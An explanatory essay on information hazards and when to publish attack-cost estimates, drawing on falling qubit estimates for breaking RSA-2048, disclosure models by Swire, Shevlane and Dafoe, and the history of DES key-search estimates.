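# Information hazards in dual-use research and when to stop publishing attack-cost estimates

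## What is an attack-cost estimate, and what makes information hazardous?

An attack-cost estimate is a published figure for the money, time, equipment or skill that an attack would need. These estimates usually come from dual-use research, which can serve both protection and attack. A bank or a government can use an estimate to decide how soon to replace a vulnerable system, but an attacker can use it to decide that the attack is worth attempting. The risk of harm from spreading true information in this way is called an information hazard. Cryptographers, nuclear physicists, biologists and AI developers have all had to decide whether to publish results that carry this risk.

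One well-documented series of estimates concerns RSA-2048, an encryption scheme on which banking, software updates and many secure websites rely. In *Surface codes*, Fowler, Mariantoni and colleagues (2012) estimated that breaking a key of about that length would take a billion physical qubits, the hardware units of a quantum computer. Gidney and Ekerå (2019) lowered the estimate to 20 million in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours*. In May 2025, Gidney (2025) lowered it to under one million in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million*. In February 2026, a paper from the Sydney start-up Iceberg Quantum, *The Pinnacle Architecture* by Webster, Berent and colleagues (2026), lowered it to under 100,000. A month later, Cain, Xu and colleagues (2026) at the Californian start-up Oratomic claimed in *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable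 atomic qubits* that about 10,000 could be enough, though with much longer running times.

Nobody has built a machine that could run any of these attacks. Cain and colleagues say the most advanced processors of early 2026 had at most a few hundred physical qubits. The estimates fell mainly because researchers found better algorithms and better ways of correcting errors.

### Keys, factoring and qubits

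Public-key encryption gives each user a pair of keys. Anyone can use the public key to lock a message, but only the holder of the private key can unlock it. In RSA, the public key contains a large number N, which the owner makes by multiplying two secret prime numbers. In RSA-2048, N has 2,048 binary digits, or up to 617 decimal digits (Farkas, 2026, *A Quantum Computer Could Crack Major Internet Encryption in Just 3 Days*). Multiplying the primes takes an instant, but nobody knows how an ordinary computer could recover them from N in a reasonable time.

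Elliptic-curve cryptography, the other public-key scheme that matters here, hides a secret number that connects two points on a curve. Finding that number is even harder for ordinary computers than breaking RSA, so users settled for shorter keys of 256 bits. Those shorter keys help a quantum attacker. In *On reducing the cost of breaking RSA-2048 to 100,000 physical qubits*, the quantum computing researcher Scott Aaronson points out that the resources needed for a quantum attack depend mostly on key length, and he expects elliptic-curve cryptography to fall a little before RSA.

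Both attacks use Shor's algorithm, which the mathematician Peter Shor published in 1994. For RSA, it turns factoring into a search for a repeating pattern. The attacker picks a number g, divides g, g², g³ and so on by N, and looks at the remainders. These start to repeat after r steps, called the period. For at least half of the choices of g, r is even and the numbers g^(r/2) − 1 and g^(r/2) + 1 each share a factor with N, which simple arithmetic can extract. With N = 15 and g = 7, the remainders are 7, 4, 13, 1 and then repeat, so r is 4. The remainder halfway through the cycle is 4, and 4 − 1 and 4 + 1 give the factors 3 and 5. For a 2,048-bit N, the period is far too long to find by listing remainders. A quantum computer instead works on a superposition, a state that combines all the exponents, and the attacker calculates r from a measurement at the end.

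The arithmetic inside that superposition takes the most work. Researchers measure this work in Toffoli gates, because engineers can build any arithmetic operation from them. A Toffoli gate flips the third of three qubits only if the first two are both "on". Gidney's 2025 attack needs about 6.5 billion of these gates.

Physical qubits fail too often to complete a computation with billions of steps. Error correction therefore spreads the information of one reliable logical qubit over many physical ones, so that the control system can detect and correct faults. Fowler and colleagues estimated about 14,500 physical qubits per logical qubit, but Gidney's 2025 design uses 1,352 for an active logical qubit and 430 for a stored one.

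A cryptographically relevant quantum computer is one large and reliable enough to break the public-key encryption in use today. The defence against it is post-quantum migration, which means replacing vulnerable encryption with schemes that cryptographers believe such a machine could not break.

### What each figure assumes

A qubit count alone is not enough to judge an attack's cost, because the researchers assumed different machines and running times. The table adds these details and an October 2026 estimate from *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* by Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, most of whom work at the French company Alice & Bob. The fourth column gives total effort in millions of qubits multiplied by days, a measure Gidney and Ekerå also use. A cycle is one round of error checking. The 120-year figure comes from Physics World's *New findings shorten the road to cryptographically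 relevant quantum computers*.

| Estimate for RSA-2048 | Physical qubits | Running time | Million qubit-days | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fowler and colleagues, 2012 | about 1 billion | about 1 day | 1,100 | flat grid of qubits; errors at a tenth of the rate the code can tolerate; a 2,000-bit number |
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours | about 6 | flat grid with links between neighbours only; 0.1% gate errors; cycle of 1 microsecond |
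| Gidney, 2025 | under 1 million | under a week | about 4.5 | as in 2019 |
| Webster and colleagues, February 2026 | under 100,000 | about a month | about 3 | error rate and cycle as in 2019, but links beyond neighbours |
| Cain and colleagues, March 2026, smallest design | about 11,000 | about 120 years | about 480 | movable atoms; cycle of 1 millisecond |
| Cain and colleagues, March 2026, faster design | about 102,000 | 97 days | about 10 | the same, with many operations in parallel |
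| Pappalardo and colleagues, October 2026 | 22,593 | 3.14 days | 0.07 | "cat" qubits that avoid one kind of error for about 100 years |

Between 2012 and 2019, the attack came to require fewer resources by any measure. In the design by Fowler and colleagues, less than 6% of the billion qubits held the calculation itself. The rest prepared special states that are used up by Toffoli gates. The calculation needed about 300 billion of those gates in sequence, while Gidney and Ekerå's design needed 2.7 billion in total.

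The next estimate fell from 20 million qubits to under one million, but the running time rose from eight hours to about five days, so the total effort hardly changed. Gidney kept the physical assumptions of 2019, which makes the comparison fair. He built on a 2024 method by Chevignard, Fouque and Schrottenloher for working with approximate remainders in small registers. Their version saved qubits but needed about a thousand times more operations than earlier work; according to Google's *Tracking the Cost of Quantum Factoring*, Gidney's refinements reduced that to about a factor of two. He also stored idle qubits three times as densely. The trade still favours the attacker, because builders of quantum computers are short of qubits and can probably accept a longer running time.

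Gidney wrote in 2025 that he saw no way to cut the qubit count by another factor of ten without changing his physical assumptions. The researchers who reached lower counts in 2026 changed them. Webster and colleagues use low-density parity-check codes, which pack many logical qubits into one block of physical qubits but need links between qubits that are not neighbours. Their design also depends heavily on speed. If a cycle takes one millisecond instead of one microsecond, at the same error rate, a one-month attack needs 9.5 million qubits. Aaronson called the claim of 100,000 qubits plausible but said that he had not verified the details and that the long-range links were his main worry. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) say that half a million qubits on an ordinary grid would probably be easier to build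 than a smaller machine of the Pinnacle type, in which some qubits need links to ten others. Most of them work at Google, which builds the ordinary kind, so they have a stake in the comparison, but they give specific engineering reasons.

The March 2026 figure needs the most careful reading. The count of just under 10,000 qubits is for attacking 256-bit elliptic curves. The smallest design for RSA-2048 has about 11,000 qubits, but its attack would take 120 years, which threatens very few secrets. The faster design would take 97 days, but Cain and colleagues describe its qubit count as preliminary. *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor* (Xue and Covey, May 2026) gave a higher estimate of half a million atomic qubits for a machine made of many linked modules.

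Cat qubits are superconducting circuits designed to suppress bit-flips, one of the two basic kinds of qubit error. Pappalardo and colleagues assume roughly a century between bit-flips. According to UA.News' *Researchers estimate RSA-2048 could be cracked in 3 days*, the company's researchers have reported an average of 44 minutes between bit-flips. If a bit-flip occurs about once an hour, the estimate doubles to about 45,000 qubits.

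Pappalardo and colleagues attribute the long decline to improvements in the algorithm, the hardware and the error correction. Researchers can improve the algorithm and the error correction with little more than theory and simulation, so an estimate can drop tenfold in a year without any new machine. Google's Willow chip has 105 qubits. The largest array of atoms physicists have trapped holds 6,100, which is closer to 10,000, but nobody has yet computed with it.

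### Levels of disclosure

Researchers can disclose an attack in steps. They can say that it exists, publish an estimate of the resources it would need (an attack-cost estimate), publish the method in enough detail for someone to carry it out, or release a working tool that takes much less skill to use. Shor's 1994 paper showed that an attack on RSA exists and gave its principle. The 2012 figure of a billion qubits was an attack-cost estimate. In 2025, Gidney published an estimate and a method together, with reference code in the paper and more files in a public archive. A working tool would also need a quantum computer powerful enough to run the attack, which doesn't exist yet. That last step may become short, since Aaronson expects that hackers could submit published circuits to powerful quantum computers as these become available through cloud services.

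How much each step helps an attacker depends on the field. For a flaw in ordinary software, a competent programmer may quickly turn the method into a tool. For the quantum attack, most of the remaining expense is for hardware, and a complete set of circuits is of no immediate use without it.

Publishing an attack's cost can also reveal part of its method. Researchers need to state the assumptions behind an estimate to make it convincing, and an expert can often tell from those assumptions how the attack was made more efficient. For example, "fewer than 100,000 qubits" gives only the cost, but adding "with low-density parity-check codes" hints at the method. In March 2026, Babbush and colleagues tried to keep the two separate by publishing the cost of an attack on elliptic curves and withholding the circuits.

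### Bostrom's types of information hazard

The usual vocabulary for these risks comes from philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011). He defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He catalogued ways in which knowledge can cause harm, but took no position on policy and left open how common or serious these harms are relative to the benefits. Six of his types matter for attack-cost estimates.

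- A data hazard lies in specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen.
- An idea hazard lies in a general idea without the details, such as the thought that a fission reaction could drive a bomb.
- An attention hazard arises when someone points to a potent possibility that is already public, as when a debate about defence against viruses suggests to an adversary that viruses make good weapons.
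- A template hazard lies in a model that others can imitate, such as a firm's way of organising its work, which a competitor copies.
- A signalling hazard arises when an act of communication reveals something about the sender, or seems to, as when a serious scholar takes up a topic popular with cranks and colleagues think less of her.
- An enemy hazard is the added threat from an opponent who has gained information, for instance through spies who obtain the blueprints of a new weapon.

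Bostrom defines an enemy hazard by its effect and the other five types by how the information is conveyed, so one disclosure can belong to two types. For example, the circuits for a quantum attack are a data hazard, and they are also an enemy hazard if an adversary obtains them.

An estimate that doesn't include a method escapes the first label but can still fall under several others, including idea hazard. Bostrom observes that merely demonstrating that something is possible makes others more likely to succeed in repeating it. A lower estimate is weaker evidence than a demonstration, but rival groups can still learn from it that an attack needing fewer resources exists and is worth looking for. Harry Zhou, a physicist at MIT, made this point about the Google result to Physics World, saying that people who now know what is possible might come up with related constructions.

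Estimates can also direct attention, because they rank targets. Cain and colleagues give 10 days and about 26,000 qubits for a 256-bit elliptic curve, against 97 days and about 102,000 qubits for RSA-2048. An attacker with a single machine and limited time could use these figures to choose a first target without seeing any circuits. Headlines increase this attention. Webster and colleagues' original title referred to "breaking RSA-2048", but Aaronson persuaded them to change it because he expected journalists to report that somebody had already done it. CHIP's *Szyfrowanie bankowe może paść w 90 minut?* (2026), whose headline means "Could bank encryption fall in 90 minutes?", explains in the article that the machine does not exist and that a broken RSA key would not by itself open anyone's account. A reader who stops at such a headline takes away something partly false, and to that extent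 the harm lies outside Bostrom's definition, although the headline still draws attention.

The signalling hazard depends on who publishes. An estimate from a university theorist is mainly mathematics. But when a company that builds quantum computers publishes a low estimate, withholds the circuits and, as Physics World reports of Google, sets a 2029 deadline for its own migration, outsiders may conclude that it expects the machine fairly soon. Withholding information can also be a signal. Bostrom warns that an adversary who notices an attempt at concealment may infer that the hidden idea is valuable and invest more in finding it.

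The clearest enemy hazard comes from what Google calls "store now, decrypt later", in which an adversary records encrypted traffic today and keeps it until a quantum computer can decrypt it. Storage is worth paying for only if the wait is short enough, and a falling attack-cost estimate shortens the expected wait. Defenders need the same estimate to judge how long a secret sent today will stay secret. The estimate alone is not enough to determine whether publication helps the adversary or the defender more.

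### Who reads the estimates

Standards bodies have to turn the estimates into deadlines. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, whose standards many companies follow, proposed in a draft report to deprecate vulnerable encryption after 2030 and disallow it after 2035. Gidney endorses these dates in the paper where he gives the estimate of under a million qubits. He does not expect a sufficiently large machine by 2030, but he prefers security "to not be contingent on progress being slow".

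Governments read the estimates and sometimes help to write them. When Ekerå and Gidney published the 2019 figure, Ekerå worked for the Swedish Armed Forces as well as for a university. They offered the figure as a guide to when authorities should mandate migration, but asked readers to treat their numbers as ballpark figures, since doubling the error rate alone would raise the qubit count by more than a tenth. Google has moved Chrome traffic to a post-quantum standard. Babbush and colleagues expected policymakers and the financial sector to scrutinise their paper, and worried about its effect on markets. They warned that unsubstantiated estimates could amount to an attack on trust in a cryptocurrency, which has value only while people trust it.

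Among the readers of attack-cost estimates, investors have the clearest influence on the numbers. Iceberg Quantum, Oratomic and Alice & Bob are all young companies, and each has reason to show that its own approach needs few qubits. CHIP makes this point about Alice & Bob and adds that the estimate had not yet passed peer review. This incentive encourages optimistic assumptions about hardware, though it is no reason to think the calculations are wrong. Attackers and defenders who plan from the lowest published qubit count adopt the same optimistic assumptions.

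## When does a published estimate help defenders more than attackers?

Publishing an attack-cost estimate helps defenders on balance if it speeds up the defence more than the attack. That depends on what each side already knows and how it can use the estimate. Security experts have long disagreed about whether secrecy helps. Computer scientists often say that there is no security through obscurity, but "loose lips sink ships" was a slogan of the Second World War.

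### When secrecy works

In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, Peter Swire (2004), a law professor and former chief counsellor for privacy in the Clinton administration, tried to work out when each slogan is right. He asked how far a disclosure helps attackers, by pointing out a weakness they would have missed, and how far it helps defenders, by showing them a fix or alerting more of them to the problem. The answers give four combinations, which he named as follows.

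| | Little help to defenders | Much help to defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Little help to attackers | Public domain | Open source |
| Much help to attackers | Military | Information sharing |

Most attack-cost estimates probably belong under information sharing, because both sides learn something from them. Neither slogan settles those cases.

*What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, an earlier draft by Swire (2001), explains the disagreement with the example of a pit hidden under leaves. The first trespasser falls in, but if he survives and tells his friends, they walk around it. Secrecy therefore works best against a first attack. Hackers can attack firewalls, mass-market software and encryption repeatedly at little cost, so their designers have to assume attackers will learn how the defence works.

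The same reasoning applies only partly to a new attack on RSA. Anyone can study the algorithm in private for years, which makes others more likely to find an improvement that its discoverer withheld. But finding a better quantum algorithm takes rare expertise, whereas a trespasser can discover a hidden pit just by falling in, so an attack could stay secret for longer than a defence.

Swire concluded that disclosure helps the defenders of a military base little, since their commanders know who they are and can order changes. It helps more when a system has many outside users, when nobody can reach the friendly ones without also reaching attackers, and when nobody has the authority to make users act. RSA fits this description well, since no one could brief all its users in confidence. This is a good argument for publishing the cost of an attack, but it doesn't show that all those users need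 the attack's circuits.

### What each side can do with a result

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, break the problem down further. How much publication helps attackers depends on whether they would get the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. How much it helps defenders depends on whether they already knew of the danger, how many people will now work on a fix, whether a good fix exists, and how hard that fix is to spread.

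Publishing a flaw in ordinary software usually does well by these standards, because programmers can often write a patch within weeks and automatic updates deliver it. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a weakness in the master-key systems of large buildings. A computer-security researcher published it in 2003, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. He knew of no complete remedy except giving up master keys, so the owners would have had to change their locks building by building.

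Public-key encryption falls between these cases. Post-quantum schemes already exist, and a browser maker can add one through an update, but thousands of other organisations have to replace their own systems. US officials appear to expect that to take until about 2035, their draft deadline for disallowing vulnerable encryption.

Publication can also put pressure on defenders who know about a weakness and have done nothing. In *Is this Paper Dangerous?*, Shapiro and Siegel (2010) credit a series of US government reports on weak defences at commercial nuclear power plants with a key role in overcoming the industry's resistance to stricter standards. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, however, the security engineer Eric Rescorla found no good data showing that embarrassment leads software companies to write safer products. Regulators can compel a nuclear operator to act, which may account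 for some of the difference.

The balance also changes over time. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, note that information becomes more hazardous when the technique it relies on is about to get much cheaper. They compare a dangerous project to a puzzle in which the hardest piece to find is the most hazardous. In a quantum attack, the hardest piece to find is still the machine, but once suitable machines exist, it could be the circuit.

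### The exposure-window model

A simple model can combine these points. It is only an illustration, and the numbers in it are invented.

Suppose the researchers don't publish their estimate. Let A be the expected date of the first feasible attack, and D the expected date when the defence is complete. The exposure window, D − A, is the period when attacks are possible and some systems remain unprotected. If D comes before A, there is no exposure.

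Publishing brings D forward by d years. It also brings A forward by a years, but only if the attacker would not have found the result alone. If the attacker would have found it with probability r, the average gain to the attacker is a(1 − r). The window after publication is then

(D − A) − d + a(1 − r).

Publishing shortens the window when d is greater than a(1 − r).

Suppose the window would be two years without publication. In the early case, most defenders have not started, and they finish a year sooner because of an alarming estimate, so d = 1. The estimate would save an attacker half a year, so a = 0.5, but there is an 80% chance that the attacker would have found it anyway. The attacker's average gain is 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.1 years. Publication shrinks the window to 2 − 1 + 0.1 = 1.1 years.

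In the late case, defenders have been replacing their systems for years and can't go much faster. Another warning saves them only about five weeks, so d = 0.1. The result is now a difficult refinement that few people could find, so r = 0.2. It would still save an attacker half a year, so the average gain is 0.5 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.4 years. The window grows to 2 − 0.1 + 0.4 = 2.3 years.

The answer reverses mainly because d has fallen. With d at 0.1 and r still at 0.8, the window would be exactly two years and publication would make no difference. The lower r adds another 0.3 years to the window. Shevlane and Dafoe give a reason to expect a small d at this stage, which is that warning defenders is redundant when they already know of the problem.

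It is less certain that r falls over time, because more people now work on quantum attacks than ten years ago, which could make rediscovery more likely. But a would probably rise as machines improve, for the reason Lewis and colleagues give. If a doubled to one year, late publication would lengthen the window to 2.1 years even with r at 0.8.

Rescorla had made a similar comparison for software flaws, using costs instead of years. If the finder discloses a flaw, attackers exploit it publicly, at a cost of C_pub. If the finder says nothing, there is no cost unless an attacker rediscovers the flaw, with probability p_r. In that case users suffer a period of secret attacks, costing C_priv, and then the public attacks as well. Disclosure pays only if

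p_r(C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub.

If the secret attacks would do a quarter as much damage as the public ones, disclosure reduces the total damage only when p_r, the probability that attackers would rediscover the flaw, is above 0.8. That condition is demanding, even though Rescorla deliberately favoured disclosure by assuming that only attackers would rediscover the flaw, because attackers can exploit a software flaw as soon as they read about it, while many users install the patch months late. But nobody can yet carry out the quantum attack, so an estimate published today gives defenders time before any harm begins. Rescorla's pessimism will apply more directly once quantum computers capable of the attack exist.

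### Separate values for the cost and the method

Publishing the cost of an attack and publishing its method can each help defenders and attackers by different amounts. An organisation can set its migration deadline without seeing the circuits. However, outside experts may need the circuits to check the estimate, and a confirmed estimate is more likely to persuade reluctant managers.

Suppose that publishing the estimate alone gives d = 0.8 and a = 0.1, and that including the method adds 0.2 to d and 0.4 to a, for the same totals as in the early case. If r is 0.2, publishing only the estimate shortens the two-year window to 1.28 years, while publishing both shortens it to 1.4. The method helps the attacker more than the defender here, so the researchers should withhold it. If r is 0.8, the estimate alone gives 1.22 years and both give 1.1, so they should publish both. Withholding the method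 is worthwhile only if attackers are unlikely to find it themselves.

A working tool probably has a much higher value of *a* than a description. Rescorla cites research by Browne and colleagues on software flaws, in which intrusions stayed fairly low while attackers had only a description and rose sharply once tools were available. *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability* uses similar reasoning in its guidance for biologists, which is that someone who wants to point out a weakness should take as few steps as possible towards an actual biological hazard.

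The benefits and risks of sharing an estimate also depend on who receives it. In a forum post on biological information hazards, Crawford, Adamson and Ladish observe that telling one key researcher can sometimes bring almost all the benefits of sharing an idea while avoiding most of the risk. This works if one person or a small group can fix the problem. It would work badly for RSA, because the defence depends on many separate users.

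### Several attackers

The model has one attacker, but a published estimate reaches many attackers with different skills. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication most helps those in a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to use a result but not to discover it. Within that zone, a scientific insight is most useful to skilled groups that came close to finding it themselves, while code is most useful to less skilled groups, since experts could rebuild it from the paper.

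Suppose d = 0.3 and a = 0.5, and two attackers are interested. An intelligence agency would find the result on its own with probability 0.9, and a criminal group with probability 0.1. Publication shortens the two-year window to 1.75 years for the agency and lengthens it to 2.15 years for the criminals. Whether publication helps overall depends on how much harm each could do.

Lewis and colleagues argue that researchers can share easily discovered results when the likely attackers are few and sophisticated, because those attackers probably have them already. They consider publishing even these results risky when the attackers are many and unskilled, since many of them could not have found the results themselves.

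For now, anyone able to build a machine that breaks RSA could probably also hire people to improve the algorithm, which suggests a high r. This would change if customers could use quantum computers through the cloud, as Aaronson expects, because many of them would be in the Goldilocks zone, able to run a published circuit but not design it themselves.

### Data stolen now and decrypted later

The model also assumes that attacks do harm only after A, which is wrong for encrypted messages that an adversary records today and decrypts later. Suppose the migration ends in 2035 and the first quantum attack comes in 2040, so D − A is minus five years and there seems to be no exposure. If messages have to stay secret for ten years, those sent between 2030 and 2035 are still at risk, because they will be sensitive when the attack arrives.

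In general, if a secret has to last s years, the exposed messages are those sent between A − s and D, a period of D − A + s years. Publishing changes the length of this period by the same amount as before, so the condition for publishing is unchanged. However, speeding up the defence also helps when the defence is due to finish before the first attack, which strengthens the case for early publication.

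New encryption cannot protect messages that an adversary has already recorded. If secrets have to last twenty years, the exposed period in this example reaches back to 2020. The value of d doesn't affect these messages, but an earlier attack exposes more of them. Their owners can still use the estimate to decide which old secrets to stop relying on.

### Harms with no fix

If no defence is possible, d is zero, and publishing can only help the attacker unless r is 1. Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether anyone should have published research on uranium enrichment in the 1960s. Publication would have increased the ability of India and Pakistan to destroy each other's cities without helping anyone build better bunkers. They acknowledge that the spread of nuclear weapons can also deter attacks, an effect the model does not include.

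People can be wrong, however, about whether a fix is possible. In 2001, Australian researchers looking for a way to control mice published their finding that a modified mousepox virus killed vaccinated animals. Critics feared that someone could do the same with smallpox, a related virus, and some thought the work should never have appeared. But according to Lewis and colleagues, other experts thought the paper was useful because it showed that a vaccine alone would not be enough and prompted work on drugs against smallpox, so on that view d was greater than zero.

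Lewis and colleagues want a stronger justification for publishing when the worst case is a smallpox release than when it is a limited attack. In the model, greater harm makes each year of exposure worse but doesn't change whether d exceeds a(1 − r). It also makes the consequences of misjudging a or d much worse, which is a good reason to demand better evidence before publishing.

### Estimates that are wrong

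So far we have assumed that the published estimate is correct. If it is too high, defenders may relax and finish later, which makes d negative. If it is too low, defenders finish sooner but may spend money rushing unnecessarily. Outside experts can correct either error only if they have enough information to check the estimate.

Lewis and colleagues describe a case in which secrecy hindered defensive research. In 2013 researchers identified what they took to be a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralise. They withheld the genetic sequence, with the journal's agreement, because no antitoxin had been developed. This also limited the number of laboratories that could work on a countermeasure. When other laboratories received samples of the bacterium, they found that an existing antitoxin did work. The reason for withholding the sequence was therefore mistaken,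 and withholding it probably delayed the discovery of that mistake.

In the same paper, Lewis and colleagues advise researchers to be cautious when they are uncertain, because underestimating a hazard usually does more damage than overestimating it. They add that information that clarifies the hazard is very valuable. The two recommendations can conflict, as they did with the toxin. This conflict is a reason to publish at least the assumptions behind an attack-cost estimate, so that other researchers can judge whether the figure is plausible.

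### The difficulty of measuring r

The least certain number in the model is r, because it describes what attackers would have done if nobody had published. The security specialist Adam Shostack raised a related problem with Swire's approach in *Swire on Disclosure* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2004). He argued that it is hard to judge how much attackers learn from each attack, and that defenders who guess too low make bad decisions. He also noted that nobody knows how well information circulates in the underground market. In reply, Swire agreed that the amount attackers learn is often hard to estimate.

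Rescorla tried to put an upper limit on rediscovery by assuming that people find a program's flaws in random order. The chance that someone will rediscover a particular flaw is then at most the share of the program's flaws that anyone ever finds. In a mailing-list discussion, Thor Lancelot Simon objected that, in his experience, others were likely to find the same bugs he did. Rescorla (2004) agreed that the question needed more study. Researchers have since measured rediscovery for software flaws, for example in *Taking Stock* (2017), but those rates may be a poor guide to the rediscovery of new quantum algorithms, which are found much more rarely.

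People also disagree about what r should include. Researchers often argue that publishing does no harm because another group will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this argument, saying that researchers should ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. On their view, r covers only what attackers would discover themselves or learn from each other. This makes sense for a journal or funder writing a general rule, since otherwise every group could justify publishing by saying that another group soon will. It makes less sense for a single group with no influence over its rivals, because its silence may delay publication by only a few months.

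Researchers can sometimes decide without knowing r exactly. If d is greater than a, publishing shortens the window whatever r is. Otherwise, publishing shortens it only if r exceeds 1 − d/a, which is 0.8 in the late case. As d approaches zero, this threshold approaches 1, so publishing helps only if attackers would almost certainly have found the result themselves.

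## How did cryptographers come to publish the cost of breaking their own systems?

Cryptographers have no reliable measure of r either, but they have published attack-cost estimates for about fifty years. The practice grew out of a much older rule for designing ciphers.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captures everything except the key. An army can change a key in minutes, but it may need years to replace a cipher that spies have copied. Cryptographers call this rule Kerckhoffs's principle. It tells designers to assume that an attacker knows the cipher, but it doesn't require them to publish it, and armies kept theirs secret. Once a designer publishes a cipher, the main measure of its strength is how much an attacker would have to spend to find the key.

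The US National Bureau of Standards, now the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), applied the principle in the early 1970s, when it wanted a cipher to protect unclassified data. According to NIST's short history of the project, *Data Encryption Standard*, the Bureau required a cipher whose security depended only on the key, because it meant to publish everything else. IBM submitted one, and in 1977 the Bureau adopted it as the Data Encryption Standard (DES). The American financial industry came to depend on it almost entirely.

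The reasons for DES's design stayed secret. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects those of the US government, had recommended changes that made DES stronger, partly against differential cryptanalysis, an attack IBM kept secret. Outsiders could not know this in 1977, and some critics suspected the NSA of adding a hidden way in. But outsiders could work out what it would cost to try every key.

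### The price of a DES key

A DES key has 56 bits, so there are 2^56 possible keys, or about 72 quadrillion. An attacker who has a message in both plain and encrypted form can encrypt the plain text with one key after another until the result matches the encrypted form. On average, the attacker has to try half the keys. Separate chips can search separate ranges, so a machine with twice as many chips takes half as long. The cost of the search therefore depends mostly on the price and speed of a chip.

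In his foreword to *Cracking DES*, Whitfield Diffie (1998) recalls first guessing in 1975 that a machine able to break DES in a week would cost $650 million. He and his Stanford colleague Martin Hellman then lowered the figure to $20 million. Their machine would have a million chips, each testing one key every microsecond. It could test all the keys in 72,000 seconds, or 20 hours, so the average search would take ten hours. They put the cost at about $5,000 per key found, which implies running the machine around the clock for four or five years.

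Diffie and Hellman published their design for a key-search machine in June 1977, but officials had already answered it. In August 1976 the National Bureau of Standards held a workshop for industry engineers, where Diffie handed out a draft. *Report of the Workshop on Estimation of Significant Advances in Computer Technology* (Meissner, 1976) shows that the discussion focused on the chips. Existing ones took 40 microseconds or more to test a key, and a Motorola engineer expected an order of this kind to cost closer to $100 a chip than $10. According to the report's summary, a machine able to try every key in about a day would cost several tens of millions of dollars and could not be running before 1990.

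Meissner's summary leaves out a more worrying estimate from the body of the report, that a slower machine costing $13.5 million could be ready by 1982 and try every key within three months. The participants gave the slower machine a 60% chance of success, against 10–20% for the one-day machine. Three months is fast enough for an attacker seeking secrets that stay valuable for years.

Diffie and Hellman wanted a key of 128 to 256 bits. Some of the engineers thought a key that long would not fit on a single chip and could delay production by a year or two. The Bureau kept the 56-bit key. It told critics that DES would resist any practical attack for its expected 15-year life, and it promised a review every five years. The critics answered that data would stay sensitive for more than five years and that DES would be very hard to change once it was widely used.

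Michael Wiener of the Canadian company Bell-Northern Research presented a much more detailed design in 1993. *Efficient DES Key Search* (Wiener, 1994) describes a $1 million machine that would find a key in 3.5 hours on average. Wiener used only mature technology, so the figure did not depend on guesses about future chips. Diffie recalls him remarking that a director at the company could have hidden the cost in his budget. The government reissued DES anyway in December 1993. In a later bulletin, NIST called the standard adequate for unclassified data but said it would consider stronger alternatives at the next review in 1998.

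By then volunteers were breaking DES in public by pooling computers over the internet. They twice won a contest to decrypt a DES message, taking about five months in 1997 and 39 days in early 1998. Officials treated the first result as evidence of DES's strength. Robert Litt of the Justice Department told senators in March 1998 that decrypting one message had taken 14,000 computers over four months, and that the FBI did not have comparable resources.

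The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil-liberties group, thought this testimony misleading because custom chips are far faster at the job than ordinary computers. EFF's *Overview*, the first chapter of *Cracking DES*, also suggests a motive for the testimony. The government was letting companies export products with DES, but nothing stronger, if they agreed to build in government access to the keys within two years. That offer was attractive only while customers believed DES was secure. EFF was campaigning against the policy, so it had its own reason to want a low estimate of the cost of breaking DES.

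EFF built the machine, with 1,536 custom chips, for less than $250,000. According to EFF's announcement, in July 1998 the machine tested 88 billion keys a second and won the contest in 56 hours. EFF was lucky to find the key after trying only about a quarter of the possible keys. An average search would take four and a half days.

| Machine | Cost | Time to find a key | Built? |
|---|---|---|---|
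| Diffie's first guess, 1975 | $650 million | a week | no |
| Diffie and Hellman, 1976–77 | $20 million | 10 hours on average | no |
| Bureau workshop's one-day machine, 1976 | $72 million | 10 hours on average | no |
| Wiener, 1993 | $1 million | 3.5 hours on average | no |
| EFF, 1998 | under $250,000 | 4.5 days on average | yes |

Dr. Dobb's Journal's *The Current State of DES* (1998) overstates the accuracy of the earlier cost predictions by calling them "dead-on". Dollar for dollar, EFF's machine was about five times slower than Wiener's five-year-old design, even if we add the half million dollars that development might have cost him. Another cryptographer, Robert Jueneman, was much less accurate when he predicted in 1981 that half a million dollars would buy a key every hour by 1985. Still, the published estimates were a better guide to the safety of DES than the testimony.

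EFF printed the complete design, including circuit diagrams and software, so it went almost as far as releasing a working tool. It argued that Wiener's schematics should have been enough to warn people but had not been, and that other teams needed the details to check its result. The risk was probably small. EFF itself said that the machine used ideas that had circulated for years, and that someone could have built a slower or more expensive one five or ten years earlier. In the exposure-window model, r was close to 1 for any government that wanted to read DES messages.

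EFF's demonstration may have hastened the replacement of DES but did not start it, because NIST had begun looking for a successor in 1997, before the machine existed. NIST's revised *Data Encryption Standard (DES)* (October 1999) added Triple DES, which applies DES three times with two or three different keys. The Bureau and IBM had known about this fix in the 1970s. In 2001 NIST approved the Advanced Encryption Standard, with keys of up to 256 bits. NIST (2004) proposed withdrawing DES, and NIST (2005) announced the withdrawal.

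NIST withdrew DES as a federal standard in 2005, seven years after EFF built a machine to break it and 28 years after Diffie and Hellman's article estimated the cost of such a machine. Users were exposed for at least those seven years, since a rich attacker could have built a machine sooner and some users probably kept DES for longer. Diffie predicted in 1998 that people would go on using DES for decades because they had invested so much in equipment for it.

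### Secrecy orders and voluntary review

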